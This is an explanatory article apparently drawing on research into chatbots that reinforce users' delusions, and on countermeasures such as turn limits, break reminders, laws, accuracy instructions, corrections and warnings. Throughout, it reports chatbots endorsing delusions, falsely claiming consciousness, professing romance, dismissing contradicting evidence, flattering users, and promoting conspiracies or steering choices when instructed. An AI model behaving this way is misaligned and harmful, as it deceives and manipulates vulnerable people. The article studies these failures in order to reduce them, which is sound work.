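Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, using the three messages before it as context. A message counted only if it seemed to express belief in something impossible or wildly implausible, so fiction, jokes and hypothetical questions didn't count. By these labels, 15.3% of people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

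To check Gemini's labels, three people judged 20 user messages and 20 chatbot messages. Gemini had flagged 12 in each set as endorsing a delusion. A majority of the judges agreed with 8 of the 12 flags on user messages and 9 of the 12 on chatbot messages, and Gemini missed two endorsements in each set. With so few messages, the share of user flags that are correct could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The judges also agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the errors reflect how hard the task is.

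The labels describe what people wrote, which isn't always what they believed. Someone certain that the chatbot is conscious may type "make that shorter", which counts as a message without a delusion. Gemini's input also included the preceding messages, so a delusional reply could have led Gemini to flag an ambiguous message that followed. In the analysis, this would look like one message influencing the next.

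### Four paths of influence

The researchers' statistical model has four paths: from the chatbot to the person, from the person to the chatbot, and from each to their own later messages. Every endorsement of a delusion adds 1 to a running total for each path that starts from that speaker. The total then shrinks by a fixed proportion before each new message from the influenced speaker:

new total = (old total + new endorsements) × e^(−λ)

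Here λ is the path's decay rate. To predict whether a message will endorse a delusion, the model multiplies each total by the path's strength, β, and adds the results to the speaker's usual log-odds. For the person's next message, the equation is:

log-odds = person's baseline + β × total from the chatbot + β × total from the person

Each path has its own β. The half-life, ln(2) ÷ λ, is the number of messages from the influenced speaker it takes for the influence to fall by half. The last two columns of the table show how much one endorsement adds to the log-odds of the first and third messages after it, calculated as β × e^(−λt) at t = 1 and t = 3.

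| Path | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life | Added at first message | Added at third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Person to themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

With an average participant, the chatbot has a 7% baseline chance of endorsing a delusion (log-odds of −2.57). If the person has just endorsed one, that chance rises to 21% for the chatbot's next reply. An endorsement by the chatbot raises the chance that the person's next message will endorse a delusion from 5% to 8%.

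At the first message, the person's influence is about 2.4 times the chatbot's. The strength of 5.68 suggests a ratio of more than four, but that full strength never applies to a reply, because only 22% of it is left by the first one.

### When the chatbot's influence overtakes the person's

The person's influence starts out stronger but fades faster. The two are equal when:

5.68 × e^(−1.51t) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

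Dividing both sides by 1.25 × e^(−1.51t) gives 4.54 = e^(0.65t), so t is ln(4.54) ÷ 0.65, or about 2.3 messages from the influenced speaker. Messages come in whole numbers, so the person's influence is still slightly greater at the second message (0.28 compared with 0.22), and the chatbot's is greater from the third.

By the third message, neither side's endorsement of a delusion has much effect on the other. The person's endorsement raises the chatbot's odds of endorsing a delusion by about 6%, and the chatbot's raises the person's odds by about 10%. Summed over all later messages, one endorsement by the person adds 1.61 to the chatbot's log-odds, while one by the chatbot adds 0.92 to the person's. The chatbot's influence therefore lasts longer, but each of its endorsements has a smaller total effect.

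Each chatbot endorsement had a weaker effect than each human one, but the chatbots sent more than twice as many. The chatbot's estimated average influence on the person across the logs was therefore greater than the person's influence on the chatbot (0.38 compared with 0.24), though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference.

### How influence accumulates

If a second endorsement arrives before the influence of the first has faded, the two add up. This happens most on the chatbot's path to itself, because influence there has a half-life of 2.5 messages and chatbots often endorse delusions several times in a row. With the average estimates, and nothing from the person to encourage it, the chance that the next reply endorses a delusion changes like this:

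| Endorsements in a row by the chatbot | Chance that the next reply endorses a delusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 77% |

The chance levels off at about 81%, so a run eventually breaks unless the person adds to it.

In the actual logs, the chatbot's influence on itself averaged 1.09 in log-odds, compared with 0.39 for the person's influence on themselves. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot's earlier endorsements had raised the odds of another endorsement at least sevenfold. The other paths of influence reached that level in about 3% of messages or fewer. The chatbot's influence on itself also tended to stay high for longer, with a detectable correlation across 17 of its messages, compared with only four for the person's influence on the chatbot.

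A chatbot plausibly keeps endorsing a delusion it has already endorsed, since each new reply depends on the text of the earlier ones. But the subject of a conversation could produce the same pattern, because the statistical model has a baseline for each person but not for each conversation. Suppose a man has 50 chats about recipes, in which the chatbot never endorses a delusion, and 50 equally long chats about his time machine, in which it endorses one in 60% of replies. Overall, 30% of its replies endorse a delusion. But after a reply that does, the chance that the next one does too is 60%, because the chat must be about the time machine. In the statistical model, this difference would count as the chatbot's influence on itself, even if no reply affected any other.

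The researchers conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its own replies mattered more than sycophancy, which they equate with the influence the person and the chatbot have on each other. This conclusion depends on how they divide up the influence. If a chatbot still agrees with something the person wrote ten messages ago, most people would call that sycophancy. In the equations, though, the person's influence has almost vanished by then, so the continued agreement counts as the chatbot's influence on itself. The logs are better evidence that delusional stretches last than that the chatbot's self-consistency is the cause.

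The statistical model also resets every total to zero at the start of a new conversation, but someone who goes to bed convinced that a chatbot is conscious probably won't wake up neutral. The chatbot's behavior can carry over too. One participant pasted the same ritual message into many new chats to bring back the personality they had grown attached to. The estimates therefore omit influence from one session to the next, which may be important when beliefs escalate over weeks.

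### Did the chatbot influence the person at all?

People have long built delusions around radio and television, so perhaps these 19 would have become deluded anyway and the chatbots only echoed them. To test this, the researchers removed the path from the chatbot to the person and fitted the equations again. They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, which measures how probable each version made the labels that actually occurred. A value closer to zero is better. The full version scored −128,698.67 and the reduced one −130,192.91, which gives a test statistic of:

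2 × (130,192.91 − 128,698.67) ≈ 2,988

The full version has three more parameters, and if they were useless, the statistic would exceed 16 only about once in a thousand tries. The chatbot's messages therefore clearly help predict the person's, but only slightly. The log-likelihood improves by 1,494 across 180,921 messages from people, or about 0.008 per message. On average, the probability of what the person actually did is less than 1% higher under the full version than under the reduced one. With this many messages, even a slight improvement is highly significant.

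Statisticians call this kind of relationship Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. It is stronger evidence than a correlation because it accounts for the order of events, but something else may still be the real cause.

Suppose a woman who hasn't slept for days asks a chatbot, more and more insistently, whether the radio is sending her messages. Her questions aren't labeled as endorsing a delusion. The chatbot agrees that the messages are real, and in her next message she says so herself. The chatbot's reply would help predict hers, but she might have written the same thing anyway. Her wording gave the chatbot signs of growing conviction that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Labeling errors can mislead in the same way, because the chatbot's reply may reflect an earlier belief of hers that Gemini missed.

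An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to chatbots that encourage or challenge their delusions, but the researchers point out that this would be unethical.

### Replaying the logs with other chatbots

Researchers can experiment on the chatbot's side of a conversation without putting anyone at risk. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the donors, each up to 20 messages long, and had other models answer the person's messages. For each message, the model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. GPT-5.1 judged whether the replies showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious.

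Chatbots had shown the delusional behaviours in 86.2% of the original replies. Given the same messages, GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, showed them in 15.6% of its replies and Grok 4.20 in about 70%. But these comparisons exaggerate the improvement. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and when it answered the messages again, its rate was 50.3%. The researchers had selected stretches in which the behaviours were common, so some regression toward the mean was inevitable. The original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier chats that the replay left out. GPT-4o's 50.3% is therefore a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4's rate was still much lower.

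The researchers also varied how much of the earlier conversation GPT-5.4 was given. For every 100 extra messages, its rate of delusional behaviours rose by about 4 percentage points and its rate of expressing a bond with the person rose by about 6. When people expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model was given 350 more messages. But only stretches late in long conversations have that many earlier messages, so part of this increase may come from comparing different stretches.

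This is stronger evidence than the original logs that a long history affects a chatbot's replies, because the researchers controlled how much of the history the chatbot saw. It doesn't isolate the chatbot's influence on itself, because the extra messages came from both the user and the chatbot. The figures per 100 messages already adjust for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviours, so something else about the longer history must have mattered too. To separate the user's influence from the chatbot's, researchers could make only the chatbot's earlier replies more sober and measure how much the next reply changes.

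### Behaviours that go with longer conversations

In the companion study, Moore and colleagues also looked for behaviours that might keep people talking. They labelled every message for 28 features and compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, such as halfway through. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. When the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious, the rest was more than 50% longer. False claims about the chatbot's abilities and remarks about the grand significance of the person's ideas were also associated with longer conversations.

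It is tempting to conclude that chatbots keep people talking by professing love or consciousness, but the comparison can't show this. The number of messages left depends on the total length:

messages left = total length × (1 − share completed)

Halfway through, a chat of 100 messages has 50 left and a chat of 1,000 has 500 left, so comparing messages at the same relative position is the same as comparing the total lengths of their conversations. The result shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. The researchers acknowledge that romance may prolong conversations or may simply take time to develop. Comparing all the conversations that reached, say, 50 messages would be more informative, because it could show whether those with a romantic message by then went on for longer.

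The labels are also more reliable for some behaviours than others. In the check of 20 messages per feature, human judges confirmed 11 of the 12 chatbot messages that Gemini had flagged for romantic interest and 13 of the 14 it had flagged for claims of consciousness. They confirmed only 4 of 13 for grand significance and 5 of 14 for false claims about abilities.

Another pattern resembles the statistical model's path from person to chatbot. After a person expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was far more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and more likely to imply that it was conscious. But some of the difference arises because romantic messages cluster in the same conversations.

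### How common is this in ordinary use?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide the best available estimate of how often ordinary conversations carry a similar risk. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were studying disempowerment, by which they mean that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

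The most relevant category is "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation will give someone a false picture of the world. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the person had actually adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
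| Signs that the person was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

The researchers also looked for adopted beliefs in conversations with only moderate potential, so the second group isn't just a subset of the first. Some of these people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of their new beliefs, and most expressed no regret. The true rate is probably higher, since people can adopt a false belief without showing it in the chat.

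About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of disempowerment, compared with 5% of those about health and fewer than 1% of those about software. Software accounted for about 40% of all use, so the overall rates understate the risk in personal conversations.

Some patterns in the donated logs also appeared here. Reality distortion came most often from the chatbot validating what the person already believed, and seldom from outright fabrication. In most conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the distortion grew as the chat went on, but when people handed over moral judgments or personal decisions, the pattern was usually stable. These descriptions are fairly rough because Claude derived them from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

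The 0.076% figure is also less certain than the sample size suggests. On a test set, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale from none to severe. That is a lenient standard, because someone who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. If Claude wrongly rated just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

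The rates are also per conversation, which makes it hard to say how many people are affected. At a rate of 0.076%, 100,000 conversations would include 76 severe ones, which could come from 76 different people or all from one person. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell these possibilities apart or detect a belief that grew over several conversations. Other companies' chatbots may have different rates.

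In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did those in which people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. A company that trained its chatbot mainly to earn good ratings might therefore make the problem worse. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the chatbots changed or the people using and rating them did.

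### What 19 people can show

In the donated logs, publicly available chatbots endorsed people's delusions many thousands of times, even allowing for errors in the labels. The logs also contain details that a survey would miss. When one participant shared articles and other people's accounts that contradicted the idea of a conscious AI, the chatbot dismissed them. Bayesian simulations assume that outside facts pull a person back toward the truth, but those facts may not have that effect if the person asks the chatbot how to interpret them.

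Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral (*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, 2026). Many of the log donors also gave interviews, and Moore and colleagues report that the donors' accounts matched their logs. This agreement makes it less likely that the researchers mistook role-play for belief, at least in those cases.

The logs can't show how likely a chatbot is to lead someone into a delusion, because everyone in the sample had delusions. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of them. Chatbots might influence themselves just as strongly in chats with millions of people who never become deluded, and these 19 logs would look the same.

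Self-selection probably also affected which delusions the researchers could study. People who join a support group have usually come to see the chatbot as harmful. Those who still believe in their discovery, or whose strange idea faded after one evening, have little reason to join. The logs may therefore contain too many long, severe cases, and influence might fade faster in more ordinary conversations.

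The 390,000 messages allow fairly precise estimates for these 19 people, and the chatbot's influence on them seems consistent. Its strength averaged 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so if it follows a bell curve, it would be positive for about 98% of similar people. But the sample is small and made up of people who sought help after a crisis, so we can't use it to estimate the average for everyone who uses a chatbot.

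Researchers could find out which of the four paths, if any, are unusual in these cases by fitting the same equations to the logs of people who used chatbots just as heavily but did not become deluded. The equations need only the order of the messages and a yes-or-no label for each, so a company could publish the data for this comparison without releasing the text of the chats.

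## Limits on conversation length and timed reminders

If a chatbot's earlier messages help sustain a false belief, one remedy is to end the conversation and start a blank one. Microsoft did this in February 2023, though its aim was to steady its Bing chatbot rather than protect users' judgment. The chatbot was just over a week old, and some of its replies were hostile. Prakash (2023) describes an exchange in which it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user identified himself as a journalist.

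Microsoft responded by limiting Bing Chat users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long sessions could confuse the model. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the context, which is the text of the conversation so far. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) reports that the problems occurred in sessions of more than 15 questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to mirror the user's tone, which sometimes led to replies in a style Microsoft hadn't intended.

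According to the announcement, the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the cap affected far more than 1% of conversations. A Microsoft spokesperson told Comeau that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages, so about a tenth had 15 or more. Even if that count includes Bing's replies, 15 messages is at least seven turns, which exceeds the cap.

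Microsoft began raising the cap within days, first to 6 turns and then to 8. By then, it had introduced tags that helped the model tell the user's messages, search results and its own replies apart (gHacks, *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*). The limit was 20 turns by the end of March (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023) and 30 by June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

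Microsoft's announcement contains no data on whether the cap changed what anyone believed. The daily limit was always at least ten times the session limit, so a person could discuss the same subject in ten full sessions a day.

### What a turn limit can prevent

The effect of a limit depends on when people's views move. In PersuasionTrace, the people whose views moved furthest did so early and then drifted partly back. For people like them, a limit of 20 turns would come too late to prevent much of the movement, and a limit of one or two turns might end the conversation before they drifted back.

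A turn limit also restricts the number of replies but not their length, so a company could make up for it by having its chatbot write longer replies. At 294 words per reply, the unlimited AI in the contest with expert humans would write about 1,470 words in five turns. The version held to human message lengths, at 55 words per reply, would need about 27 turns to write as much. In that contest, shorter and slower replies made the AI less persuasive over about the same number of turns.

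A late limit might still matter for the few people whose conversations run to hundreds of messages, but its effect would be hard to detect in an average. Suppose a limit of 50 messages affects 1% of conversations and reduces drift in them by 20 points on a 100-point scale. The average reduction across all conversations would be 0.2 points, which very few trials could detect. To test a late limit, researchers would have to recruit people who already have very long conversations.

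Those conversations also make up more than 1% of what people read. If 99 conversations have 8 messages each and one has 100, that one contains 11% of the messages.

### Taking a break or starting afresh

When a limit ends a session, the person gets a break and the chatbot may lose the text of the conversation, while a break reminder leaves the text in place. The estimates in *The Dynamics of Delusion* suggest that this difference matters.

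Suppose a chatbot has endorsed a man's imaginary invention in five replies in a row, and he then writes about it again as a fact. With the average estimates from the donated logs, the log-odds that the next reply endorses it too are the chatbot's baseline plus the influence of its own five endorsements and of his latest message:

log-odds = −2.57 + 2.99 + 1.25 = 1.67

That is a chance of 84%. A break and a cleared context change it very differently:

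| What happens before the chatbot's next reply | Chance that the reply endorses the invention |
|---|---|
| He carries on at once | 84% |
| He takes a day off, returns to the same chat and repeats his claim | 84% |
| The software clears the context and he repeats his claim | 21% |
| The software clears the context and he doesn't repeat his claim | 7% |

The day off does not affect the chatbot because influence in these equations fades with each message, not with time. The break could still help the man if he used it to think again or talk to a friend.

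Clearing the context probably helps less than the table suggests. Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on itself may come from the subject of the conversation, which the man can bring to a new chat. Going by the replays with GPT-5.4, removing 100 earlier messages might lower the rate of delusional behaviours by only about 4 percentage points, which is useful but far less than the drop from 84% to 21%.

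In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, clearing the context would have no effect, because the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, which she carries into the next chat. A break would help only if she came across independent evidence in the meantime. After ten agreeable replies, she would need about 50 outside facts, so an evening off would not be enough.

At least one real delusional spiral continued through many breaks. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcripts contain over a million words, or more than 33,000 a day. Even at that pace, Brooks presumably slept most nights, and he still held the delusion when he came back. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it is a reason to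 doubt that a pause is enough once someone is deeply involved.

### When the chatbot remembers

Clearing the context works only if nothing brings the old conversation back. Some chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, so a new one can start from an old belief. Suppose a chatbot has stored a note that a woman has found a flaw in the world's encryption. She opens a new chat and asks how to plan her week, and it suggests setting aside Tuesday to warn the banks, even though she hasn't mentioned the flaw in this chat.

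California addressed this problem in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

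From July 2027, the law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies by default to turn off "persistent conversational memory" for users under 18, limit their continuous sessions to one hour, and limit their total use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies that don't determine their users' ages must apply the protections to everyone, so the limits could affect adults too.

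The rules on memory are looser for users aged 16 and 17. A company may leave memory on by default if it has effective safeguards against the "degradation" of its child safety measures. The law lists limits on conversations with many turns as one possible safeguard. Users of this age may also reopen old conversations, as long as the company doesn't use the stored text to build a lasting profile of them. A 17-year-old who reaches the one-hour limit could therefore take a break and then continue the same chat, with the earlier text still available to the chatbot.

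Clearing a chatbot's context can also do harm. If a girl mentioned suicidal thoughts before the reset, the chatbot may treat her next question about painkillers as routine. Adam's Law addresses this by excluding information necessary for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

### Reminders in products and laws

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and acknowledged later that month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Claude also has break reminders, which Bonifacic (2026) recommends to users in *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard*.

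Some US states now require reminders. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, count 11 states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has required a break reminder since January 2026. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) instead requires a notice that the user isn't communicating with a human. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a similar rule in Washington State. That rule and a law in Oregon take effect in January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

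| Law | Users covered by the reminder | Interval | Content of the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is not human |
| New York | Everyone | At the start and at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
| Washington | Everyone | At the start and at least every three hours; every hour for known minors and on chatbots aimed at minors | The chatbot is not human |
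| Oregon | Minors | Every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is an AI |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | "Periodically" in long interactions, with no fixed interval | The chatbot is an AI |

When Adam's Law takes effect in January 2027, it removes SB 243's three-hour reminder, but its own reminder rules don't start until July. California law therefore seems to require no timed reminder for minors during those six months.

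The text of SB 243 includes no reason for choosing three hours. At the pace of conversations in the contest with expert humans (about 26 turns an hour) and the Levers study (about 47), a three-hour reminder would first appear after about 77 to 140 turns. If judgments mostly move in the first few turns, the reminder would come too late to prevent most of that movement. Washington's hourly reminder for minors would first appear after about 26 to 47 turns, when most of the persuasive conversations that researchers have studied would already be over.

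The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the hourly interval may protect minors better, but points out that companies may have to use different intervals depending on a user's age.

It can also be unclear when the three-hour clock restarts. According to Mondaq, New York's law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and the next begins. If a tea break ends an interaction, someone who takes one every two hours and fifty minutes could chat all day without reaching three hours. They might see only one notice, because the law doesn't require the opening notice more than once a day.

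### What a reminder might do to a person

New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that a reminder can interrupt people as they become attached to a chatbot. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he says people can know they are talking with an AI and still start to treat it as human. This is a reason to repeat the notice even to people who have already read it. But his argument is about attachment, and someone can adopt a chatbot's view of a tax without feeling close to the chatbot.

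The notice may also fail to address the belief causing the trouble. A man who thinks he has woken up a conscious machine already agrees that it isn't human, so the notice gives him no reason to change his mind. Adam's Law addresses this belief more directly for minors by requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious. It requires similar measures against excessive praise and flattery.

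Warning users that the model tends to agree with them might be more useful than reminding them that it is artificial. Such a warning worked well for the informed users in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, but those simulated users applied it perfectly to every reply, while a real person may close the notice without reading it.

A reminder could even make a chatbot more persuasive. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less and changed their views more when they believed their partner was an AI. If a reminder made people think of the chatbot as a machine again, they might stop defending their own position. But those participants were told what their partner was before the conversation began. Someone who has opened ChatGPT already knows it is an AI, so a later reminder may have a much smaller effect or none.

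The same reminder might prompt one lonely person to put down the phone and call her sister, but make another, who has nobody to call, feel more alone. A strict time limit could also do harm by ending a conversation just when a teenager has started to describe a crisis.

### Testing limits and reminders

Adam's Law requires companies to test their safety features with children and parents by January 2028 and every two years after that. The tests concern whether people can find and use the features, so they might establish that a 15-year-old can understand a reminder. They won't measure whether the reminder changes what he believes or how long he stays in the conversation.

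The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Moore and colleagues don't answer this question either, because they didn't compare people who had to stop with similar people who could continue.

A trial could separate the effect of a break from the effect of clearing the context by randomly assigning people who have long conversations to four groups:

| | Chat keeps its earlier text | Chat starts again with no text or memory |
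|---|---|---|
| No break | Continue as usual | Start again at once |
| One-hour break | Return to the same chat | Return to a blank chat |

If the break itself helps, people in the bottom row should end up with more accurate beliefs than those in the top row. If the chatbot's earlier messages are the problem, people in the right-hand column should do better. Researchers would also need to ask participants again some weeks later to find out whether any difference lasts.

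Testing a reminder requires a separate comparison between people who see it and people who don't. Many people may dismiss it immediately, so the intention-to-treat effect might be small even if the few who take a break benefit greatly.

Recording what people do after they leave would also be important. The two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law applies to the chatbots under one company's control. A teenager who reaches it could paste the old conversation into another company's chatbot and continue there. The first company would record a drop in his use, even if he spent just as long discussing the same belief.

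## Checkpoints and corrections within a conversation

A turn limit ends every conversation at the same point, even when nothing has gone wrong. A checkpoint instead requires the person or the model to restate, check or reconsider a position before the conversation continues.

### Repeating an instruction to the model

Some checkpoints require no action from the person. In *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems* (2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues piloted "periodic grounding", which uses repeated prompts to bring the model back to what the evidence supports. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction to the model, and one with no intervention. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 then scored the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot had confirmed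 unsupported beliefs.

With periodic grounding, the average score was 0.55 points lower than with no intervention (interval 0.32 to 0.73). It was only 0.03 points lower than with the single instruction, a difference that could easily be chance (interval from 0.20 lower to 0.18 higher). By subtraction, the single instruction lowered the score by about 0.52 points, so repeating it seems to have added almost nothing. Repetition might add more in longer conversations. The conversations tested had only about 24 messages, and in the replays of delusional chats, GPT-5.4 did worse when given more of the earlier conversation.

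The researchers tested the difference between grounding and no intervention by reversing the signs of the nine simulated users' differences in all 512 possible ways. Only four of these gave a result as large as the real one, so the difference must have had the same sign for all or nearly all nine users. But nine simulated users can't represent the people who use chatbots.

The AI judges may also have recognised the interventions. Liu and colleagues removed the prompts from the transcripts, but a program could identify which of the three versions it was given from the chatbot's wording 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. No people took part, so the scores measure what the chatbot endorsed rather than any change in human beliefs.

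### Telling the model to be accurate

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested an instruction of this kind on people. Models argued for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The four experiments included 3,996 Americans in total. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0–100 scale.

| Experiment | Model | Instruction about evidence | Arguing for | Arguing against |
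|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent it | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | May invent it | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o | Must be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent it | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | May invent it | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | May invent it | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The accuracy instruction cut GPT-4o's ability to raise belief in the theories by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed its ability to lower belief. The researchers recruited separately for each experiment, and participants in experiment 3 were about 11 years younger on average than those in experiment 2. But if the younger group had simply been harder to persuade, GPT-4o should also have become less able to lower their belief.

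The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. The average rise in the others (x) follows from the overall figure:

4.55 = 0.148 × (−14.4) + 0.852 × x

This gives about 7.8 points, compared with 11.9 in experiment 2. So of the 7.3 points that the instruction removed, about 4 came from weaker persuasion and about 3 from the model's failure to promote the theory. The split is rough, partly because some theories may have been easier to defend with true statements than others.

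A rise of nearly 8 points is still considerable for a model that made few false claims. The share of its supporting claims that a fact-checking model rated false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. A chatbot can truthfully write that governments have run secret experiments and that aircraft leave long white trails, and the reader may connect the two. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot misled its users in a similar way, by choosing which true facts to report.

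GPT-5.2, the fourth model in experiment 4, behaved as if it had received an accuracy instruction, although it too was allowed to invent evidence. When told to promote the theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%, and belief in them fell by an average of 14.0 points. A company can therefore build this resistance into a model. An accuracy instruction offers less protection, because anyone who controls the chatbot's instructions and wants to mislead people can leave it out.

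### Correcting a belief afterwards

After a model had promoted a theory to participants, Costello and colleagues gave them a correction. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had access to the earlier conversation and the first model's hidden instructions. This second model rebutted each false claim.

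In experiment 1, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In experiment 2, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

People who had heard only the case against their theory ended up even lower, 12.1 points below where they started in experiment 1 and 12.9 in experiment 2. People who were misled and then corrected finished about 6 and 10 points higher than that. Some of the first conversation's influence may have survived, or the correction may have been a weaker argument against the theory because it was meant to rebut particular claims. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same kind of correction to people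 who had only read the false claims in a list, or who had talked about something else.

The conditions were also unusually favourable for correction, which came immediately and from a model that had exact information about what had gone wrong. Participants had just confirmed that they had probably read false claims, so some may have lowered their ratings because the researchers seemed to expect it.

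The researchers didn't measure how long the correction lasted, and the effects of the two conversations could fade at different speeds. Suppose the first conversation raises a woman's belief by 14 points and the correction lowers it by 19, leaving it 5 points below where it started. If three-quarters of the first effect and half of the second remain a month later, her belief will be 1 point above where it started.

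Correction can undo more than an accuracy instruction prevents, but only for people who receive it. With the figures from experiment 2, a policy of correction would match the instruction when:

11.9 − 15.4 × share of people corrected = 4.55

The correction would therefore have to reach about 48% of the people who had been misled. In ordinary use, someone would have to notice that the conversation had gone wrong, and the user may be the last to notice. People may also act before the correction arrives. For example, a man may have already sent his sister an accusing message, which he can't unsend even if he changes his mind.

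### Warning the person

Warning people is another way to reduce drift, and it works even when the model has been instructed to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then discussed a political topic with a model instructed to change their view. The warning reduced movement toward the model's side by 48% (interval 37% to 60%) without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no clear further difference.

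The warning reduced movement by an average of only 2.1 points on a 0–100 scale. That is about a quarter of the average movement without a warning (8.4 points), not half, presumably because the two averages weight topics differently. The 8.4 points also include some regression toward the mean, since the model usually argued against the person's starting view.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a larger reduction, 6.8 points, when people learned that a chatbot's purpose was to persuade them. They argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder. But the warning in *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, made no clear difference (people moved 9.1 points with it and 10.9 without). Political arguments may depend more on which facts the speaker selects, so a warning about selection would give people more reason for doubt. Warnings also failed in a study of biased autocomplete.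 "Nothing helped", the researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American, perhaps because people find it harder to argue with a suggestion that finishes their own sentence.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested warnings during the conversation as well as before it. They had 150 US adults plan a trip over 15 turns and research a presentation over 13. At ten of these turns, the chatbot followed instructions to steer the person, for example with flattery or a one-sided description of two hotels. A second model checked the chatbot's messages for steering, and in two of the five groups an animated dog barked when that model detected it.

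| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions people followed |
|---|---|
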